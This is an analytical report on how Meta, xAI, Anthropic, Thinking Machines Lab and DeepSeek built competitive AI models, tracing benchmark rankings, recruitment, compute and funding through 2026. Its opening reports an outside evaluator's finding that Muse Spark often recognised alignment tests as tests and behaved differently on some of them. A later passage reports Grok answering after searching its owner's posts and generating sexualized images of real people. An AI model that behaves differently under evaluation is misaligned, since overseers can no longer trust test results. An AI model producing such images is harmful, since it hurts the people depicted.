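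Apollo Research, an outside safety evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta found early signs that this affected the model's behavior in a few alignment tests, but did not consider this a reason to delay the release.

### Three updates in eight weeks

By the end of May, Muse Spark had slipped to fourteenth on the Intelligence Index, according to Design for Online's *Muse Spark*. On 9 July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which it said surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Weiss reports. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the new version a score of 51 on the index, level with GPT-5.4 but nine points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The index had changed since April, and on the new scale the first Muse Spark scored only 43.

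Version 1.2 followed in early August. It gained 260 points on the office test, and its overall score rose to 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Version 1.3 came out on 2 September. Its strongest setting, which Meta initially offered only to partners, scored 62, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported that Meta had reached the frontier. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (66) and Claude Opus 5 (63) scored higher.

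Meta also narrowed the gap in coding. In July, version 1.1 scored 71.3 on the coding index, against 77.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder. By September, version 1.3 in Meta's own coding tool, Muse Code, roughly matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 67 on an index of coding agents. The leader scored 70, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The two indexes use different tests, so the scores are only a rough guide to how much the gap narrowed.

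The updates came about four weeks apart, which suggests that Meta was improving the post-training of an existing base model. Microsoft took more than five weeks just to pretrain MAI-Base-2. Much of Meta's progress over the summer therefore probably came from an efficient routine for collecting training tasks, running reinforcement learning and testing the results.

In August, Meta also released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters. It beat Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B on several measures, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but it was not meant to compete with the largest models.

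### Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. Meta trained both at Prometheus, which its *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as a gigawatt-scale data centre. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though the site's size does not show how much of it Meta used to train these models.

Muse Wonder scored 52 on the Intelligence Index and Muse Wonder Full scored 56. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Full version tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beat GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Meta also claimed leading results in memory, coding and work as a personal or professional agent, but it measured these itself.

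Meta also tested whether the models were good only at the kinds of tasks they had practised. It plotted the scores of Muse Wonder Full and Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that post-training had targeted against their average scores on untargeted tasks, at several levels of reasoning effort. Both models did better on untargeted tasks when they reasoned for longer. But when the two had equal scores on targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones.

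Meta attributes the difference to Muse Wonder's larger and stronger base model. If that is right, this part of the improvement came from pretraining with more compute, and better post-training could not easily have replaced it. But the comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than base model size. Both are Meta's, so the comparison also doesn't show whether Muse Wonder performs as well on unfamiliar work as Claude or GPT.

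### A lower place on private tests

Changes to the Intelligence Index provided a partial answer. On 4 September, two days after the release of Muse Spark 1.3, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions to make the index harder to game. A second revision three days later, listed in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, removed a banking test. Muse Spark 1.3 had ranked first on that test, which contributed more to the model's overall gain than any other test.

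Version 5 of the index followed on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) based 60 percent of it on private questions or withheld answers, and added difficult tests of software engineering and scientific work. Three models that had almost equal scores in early September now had widely different ones.

| Model | Early September 2026 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (maximum effort) | 62 | 36 |
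| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI | 60 | 32 |

The new score for Muse Spark comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*. Its score fell 26 points while GPT-6 Astra's fell only four, which suggests that the old index overstated the ability of Meta's model. Meta may have trained it too closely on tasks that resembled the public tests, without intending to cheat. A small base model may also be worse at the harder science and coding problems in version 5, which would fit Meta's own analysis.

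Muse Wonder's score fell less sharply, from 52 to 44, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places on version 5, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50. It led on one of the nine tests, which consists of questions about long professional documents.

Epoch AI's separate index is closer to version 5 of the Intelligence Index than to the older version. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index but was three points below Muse Wonder Full on the older Intelligence Index.

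The leaders then moved further ahead. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 65 (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*). GPT-6.2 Astra came second with about 62, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Opus 5.5 with 59 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the top two models also lead Epoch's index. By mid-November, Muse Wonder was therefore 21 points behind the leader, and Muse Wonder Full was at least 15 behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had also scored higher than Muse Wonder, with 46.

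### Ten to fifteen months

The table counts from June 2025, when Meta invested in Scale AI, because that deal brought in Alexandr Wang and began the hiring spree. Each lag is estimated from a competitor that had already reached about the same score, so the true lag may be longer. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Months since June 2025 | Score | Leader's score | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
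| Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 | 52 | 57 | 2 months, behind Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | 13 | 51 | 60 | 3 months, behind GPT-5.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August | 14 | 54 | 61 | 2 months, behind GPT-5.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September | 15 | 62 | 66 | nearly 3 months, behind Claude Fable 5 |
| Muse Wonder Full, October | 16 | 56 | 58 | a few weeks, behind Claude Opus 5.5 |

If "close to the frontier" means within six months, Muse Spark qualifies on its overall score, and Meta's mobilization time is 10 months. Counting Muse Spark is generous, given its clear weaknesses in coding and long tasks. Measured to Muse Spark 1.3, which had largely closed the coding gap, the mobilization time is 15 months.

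Version 5 suggests that the later lags are too short. The best score rose from GPT-6 Astra's 57 in early September to Fable 5.2's 65 in early November, or nearly four points a month. At that pace, a gap of 15 to 21 points equals about four to six months. This estimate is rough because it relies on a short and unusually busy period. If the leaders had been improving more slowly before September, Meta was further behind.

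Meta's own counts start later than June 2025. The nine months it reported in April go back to July, and in October it wrote that it had begun its overhaul fourteen months earlier, in August. A count from August leaves out most of the hiring spree. June is the better start for a company deciding whether to copy Meta, because recruitment is part of the time it needs.

Even the longer estimate of 15 months is about half the time Microsoft took from its Inflection deal to MAI-Base-2, or Amazon took from its Adept deal to Ergo. Once Microsoft and Amazon could, or chose to, back one team fully, each needed about 12 months, which is close to Meta's 10 to 15. Meta avoided the long period that the other two companies went through before that point.

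Meta has come closer than Microsoft or Amazon to being a real contender. Its models from two generations placed near the top of the older rankings, but both generations are far behind the leaders on version 5 of the index.

### Rank, price and customers

Meta could offer Muse Spark to billions of people without topping any ranking. The model powered the Meta AI app from the first day, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses within weeks. People who use a model inside an app they already have did not necessarily choose it over ChatGPT or Claude, so the size of Meta's audience is weak evidence of demand for Muse.

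Sales to developers started much later. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta first offered paid access in July 2026, with Muse Spark 1.1, to customers in the United States who joined a waiting list. Meta began earning money directly from the new models about 13 months after the Scale deal. Until then, its advertising business funded the work, an option a start-up would not have had.

Low prices were the main attraction of Meta's models at first. Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task to run on the Intelligence Index, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same score. Muse Wonder lost that advantage, since it cost $6.95 per task on version 5 of the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points more for $1.27.

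Meta became competitive on price again on 9 November with Muse Ember, a small model that scored 36 at $0.14 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 cost almost three times as much for the same score. A cheap model may matter more to Meta's business than a higher rank, because it must answer a vast number of simple questions in its free apps.

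### How much credit the recruits deserve

Llama 4 is the best evidence that the recruits made a difference. Meta was already spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment when that model disappointed, so compute had not been enough. Ten months after the hiring began, a laboratory led largely by newcomers had rebuilt the stack and produced a small model that ranked fourth. Several of the recruits had also built reasoning models at OpenAI or Google, and Meta's most obvious gap was the lack of one.

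Meta would probably have made some of this progress anyway. Its main competitors had already shown that reasoning models worked, and parts of the method were public. *Life After Llama* points out that Muse Spark's contemplating mode resembles a feature that Moonshot had built into Kimi K2.5. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 tied with Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark 1.2 by three points in August. Neither laboratory had Meta's recruits, so hiring famous researchers from American competitors was not the only way to reach that level.

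Other people at Meta also contributed. The company already had thousands of engineers, and in March 2026 Zuckerberg created the Applied AI unit to build what an internal memo called a "data engine" for the models. More than 1,000 physicians helped Meta prepare its health training data. Muse Spark then did best on a medical test, and those physicians probably contributed at least as much to that result as anyone hired from OpenAI.

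The effects of compute and talent are harder to separate for Muse Wonder. According to daily.dev, Meta planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, about 80 percent more than in 2025, comparing the midpoints of each year's range. It also had Prometheus. Meta attributes Muse Wonder's better handling of unfamiliar tasks to a larger base model, so the recruits probably mattered more for the first Muse Spark and compute mattered more for Muse Wonder.

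Ruoming Pang left two months before Muse Spark came out, and Jiahui Yu and Andrew Tulloch left shortly before Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder Full still tied for second place on the index in October. Their know-how may have become part of Meta's code, data and routines. But Yu and Tulloch were probably still at Meta when it designed Muse Wonder, and most of the first recruits seem to have stayed.

Muse Ember is slightly better evidence that the remaining staff could keep improving the stack. It matched Muse Spark 1.3's score on version 5 at about a seventeenth of the cost per task, less than ten weeks after that model's release. Meta had said in October that it would use Muse Wonder to develop specialized models, so that larger model may have helped to train Muse Ember. This would still require a team that could run the whole process, but the team would not have to design a new large base model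 without Yu and Tulloch.

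## xAI: a laboratory started from nothing in 2023

Meta's recruits joined a company that already had data centres, thousands of engineers and earlier models. xAI had none of these when Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and had recently bought Twitter, announced it on 12 July 2023. Two years later, one of its models took first place. By the spring of 2026, all of Musk's co-founders had left.

### The founding group

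xAI's first website listed Musk and eleven others. Most had worked at Google or DeepMind, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time. ETCentric's *Musk Staffs xAI with Execs from Top Technology Companies* (2023) adds OpenAI, Microsoft Research, Twitter and Tesla to the list of former employers.

| Founder | Earlier employer | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | August 2025 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | March 2026 |
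| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | February 2026 |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | February 2025 |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | February 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | March 2026 |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | April 2024 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | January 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto | March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | March 2026 |

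Members of the group had worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI*. xAI began as a small hiring spree that brought in several people who had already helped build large models. The founders had no licence to their old employers' code, so they wrote their own training stack around JAX, a programming library from Google.

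### Two years to first place

| Model | Months since July 2023 | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 1, November 2023 | 4 | between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in xAI's own tests |
| Grok 2, August 2024 | 13 | second on LMArena |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 19 | first on LMArena |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 24 | first on the Intelligence Index |

Grok 1 was still worse than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Grok 2's high rank comes from LMArena alone. The evidence for Grok 3 is stronger, because Artificial Analysis also found it competitive with the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

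Grok 4 scored 73 on the Intelligence Index, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to OODA Loop's *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4*. It also led the public models on two versions of ARC-AGI. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that the foundation that runs the test checked this result on questions xAI had not seen.

xAI's mobilization time, measured to Grok 3, is 19 months from its public launch, or 23 months from March 2023, when Musk registered the company. Only Meta was faster. Microsoft needed 31 months from its Inflection deal and Amazon 29 from its Adept deal, although both were already large technology companies. xAI's founders had to build everything, but unlike hires at Microsoft and Amazon, they didn't first have to work on a chatbot that ran on another company's model or on warehouse robots.

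### What Colossus explains

xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk announced on 22 July 2024 that training had started there, in a post that Converge Digest reproduces. In early September he wrote that all 100,000 of its Nvidia H100 chips were online, 122 days after work began. Fortune (2024) reports that xAI had chosen the site only in June, which doesn't quite fit, so some of the work probably began before the choice was public.

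Others had told xAI to expect the build to take 24 months, according to the company's *Our gigafactory of compute*, which also reports that doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips took another 92 days. xAI saved time by using an empty factory and by running gas turbines on the site before the grid could supply enough power. A year later, with about 30,000 newer GB200 chips added, Colossus was still the largest fully operational single cluster, excluding Google, which trains across several data centres, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

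A 24-month project started in May 2024 would have finished in May 2026, 15 months after Grok 3 came out. Fast construction therefore brought xAI's best models forward by a year or more, unless the company could have rented a similar number of chips.

Compute explains less of Grok 2's performance. Musk said that xAI had trained it on chips rented from Oracle, under a contract for 24,000 H100s. A year later Microsoft's MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000, ranked thirteenth on LMArena. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI may account for some of the difference, and neither company has published how long its training run lasted. Still, xAI's small team was already good before Colossus opened, since a modest advantage in chips is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two models.

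Experienced researchers got xAI close to the leading developers, but the Colossus cluster probably mattered more in getting it to first place. Musk said that Grok 3 used ten times as much pretraining compute as Grok 2. After doubling the cluster, xAI used it for an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning on Grok 4. Chips alone would not have been enough, as Meta had found with Llama 4.

Building the cluster so quickly was also an organizational achievement, but it relied on help from Nvidia and on what Musk's other companies knew about building factories fast. That knowledge does not help xAI keep a research team together.

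### The founders leave and SpaceX moves in

Kosic was the first to leave, less than a year after the launch, and returned to OpenAI (Mathews, 2024, *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*). The later dates in the table of founders come from press accounts. Babuschkin left to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety, and Yang said he had Lyme disease. xAI also sued over the departures of some other staff.

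On 2 February 2026 SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI, which had merged with X, formerly Twitter, the year before. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion. Seven of the eleven founders left in the next two months. Musk reorganized the laboratory in February and said this had meant parting with some people. In March he wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

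He then bought a working team, Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor in the same market as Windsurf. In April SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for joint work, and it later completed the purchase. The price is 25 times what Google agreed to pay in the Windsurf deal, but it also covered the product, which Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes as a fast-growing coding platform. A popular editor also produces a record of which suggestions programmers accept, which is useful for training.

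### Back near the top, then behind again

Grok 4 led the Intelligence Index for about four weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5. Grok 4.1 led LMArena for roughly a day in November 2025 before Gemini 3 Pro overtook it. Grok 4.3 scored 53 on the Intelligence Index at its release on 30 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). By early June it ranked twelfth, eight points behind Claude Opus 4.8, according to MEO Advisors' copy of the ranking, *AA Intelligence Index* (2026).

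The first big improvement after the rebuilding announcement came on 8 July with Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), which uses the laboratory's new name, reports a gain of 16 points over Grok 4.3 on a revised scale. Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. Artificial Analysis congratulated both SpaceXAI and Cursor. In coding, where Cursor's help should matter most, the model roughly matched GPT-5.5 at about half the cost per task.

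Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that SpaceXAI was back at the frontier, behind only Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then two months old, scored 62, so Grok was at least two months behind.

On version 5 of the index, however, Grok 4.6 scores only 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. The detailed results help explain the fall. Grok 4.6 solves 88 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 17 percent in the harder version 4.0. On a set of scientific tasks it scores 3 percent, against 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

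Training too closely on public tests may be part of the reason, as with Muse Spark 1.3. It can't be the whole reason, because in August Grok 4.6 had roughly matched Fable 5 on a private test of long office projects. The model seems to have been good at office work but weak at hard science and programming, which the new index weights more heavily.

Its successor, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September with a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports a score of 38 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, nearly twice Grok 4.6's result in the same comparison but 20 points below Claude Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 on electrical engineering and legal work. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, points out that one of the coding tests comes from Cursor, which SpaceX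 owns. When version 5 of the index appeared five weeks later, Artificial Analysis listed no Grok model among the top six.

Musk's forecasts became more modest over these months. In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after further training. A month later he rated it about level with Claude Opus 5 and thought Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). On 10 November he said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that he still expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within months.

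Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters. In mid-September Musk expected it to finish training that week, but in November it was only entering reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he blamed part of the delay on a software rewrite, in which the team replaced JAX and SGLang with its own C and C++ code. At the end of November the model was in beta testing without published benchmarks or a release date, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). It was still unreleased on 6 December, when the only news was a rumour, reported in Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026), that it would appear on the 9th.

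### Why xAI did not stay in front

xAI may have reached the frontier without the organization it needed to stay there. Musk more or less said so in March 2026. xAI also replaced much of its training stack in its fourth year, which suggests the same problem because it lost some of the benefit of having built the old one. It may gain more than it lost if the new code is faster, but so far the visible result is a delay.

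The timing of the recovery complicates this, because Grok 4.5 appeared a little over three months after the last founders left, and Grok 4.6 a month after that. Those founders may have left useful code and data behind, and work on the larger base model could have started before they went. Even so, the company did not need them on staff to get back near the top, much as Google made its largest gain of 2026 after Noam Shazeer had left.

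Faster competition explains a good deal of the slide in rank. Grok 4.3 scored 53 in April, nearly three months after Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same score. That lag of about three months was modest, but by June it was enough for twelfth place because so many developers had similar scores. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts six laboratories above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. An organization can therefore keep improving at a respectable pace and still appear to be failing.

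Money was a worry before the merger. xAI raised $10 billion in July 2025 (Bacon, 2025), but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues later asked whether it could afford Colossus 2, a gigawatt-scale data centre. It raised another $20 billion in January 2026. Later that year it could spend $60 billion on Cursor, so it was no longer short of funds, but it still fell behind in the autumn.

No public evidence connects xAI's safety controversies to its weaker results in 2026. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that when Grok 4 launched, users found that it searched for Musk's own posts before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians, and that it gave its surname as "Hitler". In January 2026, several governments investigated Grok after it produced sexualized images of real people. Forkast criticized Grok 4.6 as the second release in a row without a model card,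 the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and risks. Such episodes may put off business customers and recruits, but they did not stop Grok 4 from ranking first.

Management is harder to rule out as a cause. Grok 4.3 had only about half a trillion parameters, half as many as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, although xAI owned one of the largest clusters in the world. The small size may have been deliberate, since small models are cheaper to run, but it suggests that a shortage of chips was not what held xAI back in early 2026. Most of the people who had decided what to train for Grok 3 and Grok 4 were leaving. Their reasons are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how many left because of Musk's management and how many would have left anyway because they had valuable shares and plenty of other offers.

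## Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek: teams formed without buying a rival's staff

xAI's founders came from half a dozen employers, and all eleven left within three years. Anthropic's founders came from a single laboratory, OpenAI, where several of them had built GPT-3 together. Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek are useful comparisons because each formed without buying a rival's staff, and each lacked something that Meta or Microsoft had. Anthropic had little money at first, by the standards of this industry. Thinking Machines had famous founders and $2 billion, but no large company behind it. DeepSeek had almost nobody from the leading American laboratories.

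### The group that left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. In early 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah, all of whom had worked at OpenAI. Brown was first author on the 2020 GPT-3 paper. Kaplan and McCandlish had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws. Dario Amodei and Brown had helped develop a way of training models on human judgments, which later became a standard part of building chatbots.

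The Anthropic team could not take OpenAI's code, so it had to write a new training stack. But its members had good reason to believe that a larger version of GPT-3 would be much better, and they could estimate by how much. Few people outside OpenAI would have bet hundreds of millions of dollars on that in 2021.

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, which together is about what Microsoft reportedly paid in the Inflection deal. By December 2021 the team was publishing experiments on its own models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, under a third of GPT-3's size. Anthropic finished training a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, citing safety testing and a wish not to speed up a race. It released Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. A year later Claude 3 Opus took first place on LMArena.

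Anthropic therefore needed about 26 months to release a competitive model and 38 to take the lead. The unreleased model was ready after about 18 months, but outsiders could not test it. Meta needed only 10 to 15 months and xAI 19, though both started when far more of the method was public and they could study strong open models.

Money probably mattered more for the last step, taking first place, than for the earlier ones. The team had come close to the frontier on several hundred million dollars. It took first place only after Amazon and Google, two of the largest cloud companies, pledged up to $6 billion between them in 2023 and supplied computing power.

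Anthropic has since become the clearest example of a contender. In October 2026 its Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the Intelligence Index and came first on three of the nine tests, more than any other model, according to Artificial Analysis. Unlike xAI, Anthropic is not known to have lost any of its founders to a competitor. Anthropic's record and research on teams that move together in other professions both fit the idea that a group with a shared history works better and stays together longer.

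Still, Anthropic is in this comparison because it succeeded. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had also worked together at Google before Character.AI, but that was not enough without a backer willing to pay for the next, larger model.

### Two billion dollars before a product

Mira Murati left OpenAI, where she was chief technology officer, in September 2024. She founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with Barret Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, according to Contrary Research. Investors gave the company $2 billion that year at a valuation of $12 billion, a record for a first funding round, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports. The $2 billion was nearly three times what Anthropic had raised by April 2022. Nvidia was one of the investors, and the company later reportedly signed a multibillion-dollar deal for computing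 power with Google Cloud.

Half of the six founders left within a year. Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rehired Zoph and Metz in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Rival offers may not explain every exit, since Murati had reportedly dismissed Zoph before he rejoined OpenAI (The Next Web, 2026). Thinking Machines also gained a well-known engineer from Meta in November 2025, Soumith Chintala, who co-created the programming library PyTorch, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*.

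The company's first large model came out six months after the January departures.

| Model | Months since February 2025 | Parameters (active) | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, 15 July 2026 | 17 | 975 billion (41 billion) | best American open-weight model, behind the leading Chinese ones |
| Inkling-Small, 30 July | 17 | 276 billion (12 billion) | about equal to Inkling |
| Inkling 2 Small, 5 November | 21 | 594 billion (17 billion) | 31 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index |

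Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, three times as many as were used for K2-Horizon. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) acknowledges that the model was not the strongest available, open or closed. The ranking in the table comes from Artificial Analysis, as reported in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*, which also notes Inkling's high rate of factual errors. Two weeks later, the lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reported similar performance from a model about a quarter of the size.

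Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the next generation's gains to more efficient pretraining and one large reinforcement learning run, which included hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. In some of them, a second model judged both Inkling's approach and whether its code worked. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project would accept the model's changes, Inkling 2 Small scored 25 percent, compared with 46 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. On a set of scientific tasks, it scored 6 percent, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

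Thinking Machines' overall score of 31 was 27 points below the leader at the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 widened the gap to 34 points four days later. So after 21 months, Thinking Machines was still too far from the frontier to have a mobilization time.

That is partly a matter of choice. The company sells a service called Tinker that customers use to adapt models to their own work, and it designed Inkling as a good starting point for that. Its latest release, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), runs on a laptop. In the company's own comparison, this model beat every other open-weight model under 100 billion parameters on the programming test DeepSWE.

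Thinking Machines Lab had famous founders and a record sum of money but did not produce a frontier model, and it kept improving after half of those founders had left. This is some evidence against the idea that a few stars decide a laboratory's results, though nobody can tell how good Inkling would have been if Tulloch, Zoph and Metz had stayed.

### Luke Metz's three laboratories

Luke Metz's moves show how quickly know-how can circulate among laboratories. He returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and in the last week of August he started at Meta, where he reports to Alexandr Wang, according to Fried. The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* reports that he was at three frontier laboratories in eight months.

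Such short stays make it hard to connect a researcher with a model. Metz left Thinking Machines six months before Inkling came out, although he could have influenced its early design. He joined Meta seven weeks before it released Muse Wonder, when the team had probably finished or nearly finished pretraining. A ranking that credited each model to the people employed at its release would get both cases wrong.

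Metz could legitimately take his general skill and judgment with him, while each old employer kept its code and data. Frequent moves should therefore narrow the differences between laboratories more than they hurt the laboratory a researcher leaves. But they also make it harder for a new team to develop its own working habits, and Thinking Machines lost people before it had released a model that used what they knew.

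### Who built DeepSeek's models

Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in July 2023, the same month that Musk announced xAI. The fund already had a large cluster of Nvidia chips and engineers who knew how to run it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that the company said was comparable to OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent in a day.

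Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. The papers named 223 authors, and Zegart and Johnston found 211 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scientific work. Of these, 201 had recorded affiliations with a university, company or other institution.

Of those 201, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 197 had been at one at some point. Only 49 had any American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just a year in the United States. The American institutions include Google and Intel but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, so little of what DeepSeek knew about OpenAI's methods came from hiring OpenAI's staff.

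DeepSeek's authors had research experience, though press accounts had often described them as beginners. Half of them had at least 249 citations, and the median was 501 for the 31 people who had worked on all five papers. OpenAI's report on o1 lists 265 authors, with a median of 338. OpenAI's average was much higher, at 4,403 compared with 1,059 for DeepSeek, because a few people on its list were extremely well known. DeepSeek seems to have had many solid researchers but few very prominent ones.

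The recorded American affiliations include a children's hospital, a drug company and a fuel cell maker, which are unlikely workplaces for people who train language models, so OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with other people who share their names. Such errors would inflate the team's foreign affiliations and citation counts, so DeepSeek's team may have been more home-grown and less experienced than these numbers suggest. The author lists also include people who labelled data or handled business and compliance, who make up about a quarter of the 197 names on the V3 paper.

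A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers, which brought the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before. Only ten of the 31 core authors had done so, which suggests that foreign experience was more common among them than in the rest of the team.

The update also found 31 people who had worked on all seven papers. Anyone who worked on all seven also worked on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people counted a year earlier. Papers sometimes credit people who have since left, so this does not prove that DeepSeek kept all of them, but it still contrasts sharply with xAI.

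DeepSeek also had far fewer chips. It trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which took 2.788 million hours of chip time. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the chip time comes to $5.6 million, hence the famous claim that V3 cost $6 million. That figure covers only the final run, not salaries, failed attempts or earlier small experiments. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that the compute really cost about half a billion dollars.

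R1 appeared 18 months after DeepSeek's founding, and Grok 3 appeared 19 months after xAI's launch. Grok 3 ranked higher, and xAI had far more chips. But DeepSeek, with hardly any recruits from American laboratories, had come close to the frontier just as fast as xAI, which had founders from OpenAI and DeepMind.

### Two months behind, or eight

Estimates of how far DeepSeek trails depend heavily on who runs the tests. The table measures each lag from the release of the model that DeepSeek had roughly matched.

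| DeepSeek model | Matched or beat | Lag | Who compared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM 67B, January 2024 | GPT-3.5, in open-ended answers | 14 months | DeepSeek |
| Coder-V2, June 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, in programming | 7 months | DeepSeek |
| R1, January 2025 | OpenAI's o1, in reasoning | 1 to 4 months | DeepSeek |
| V4 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months | DeepSeek |
| V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |

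The range for R1 depends on whether the count starts with the full o1 or with the preview that OpenAI released in September 2024.

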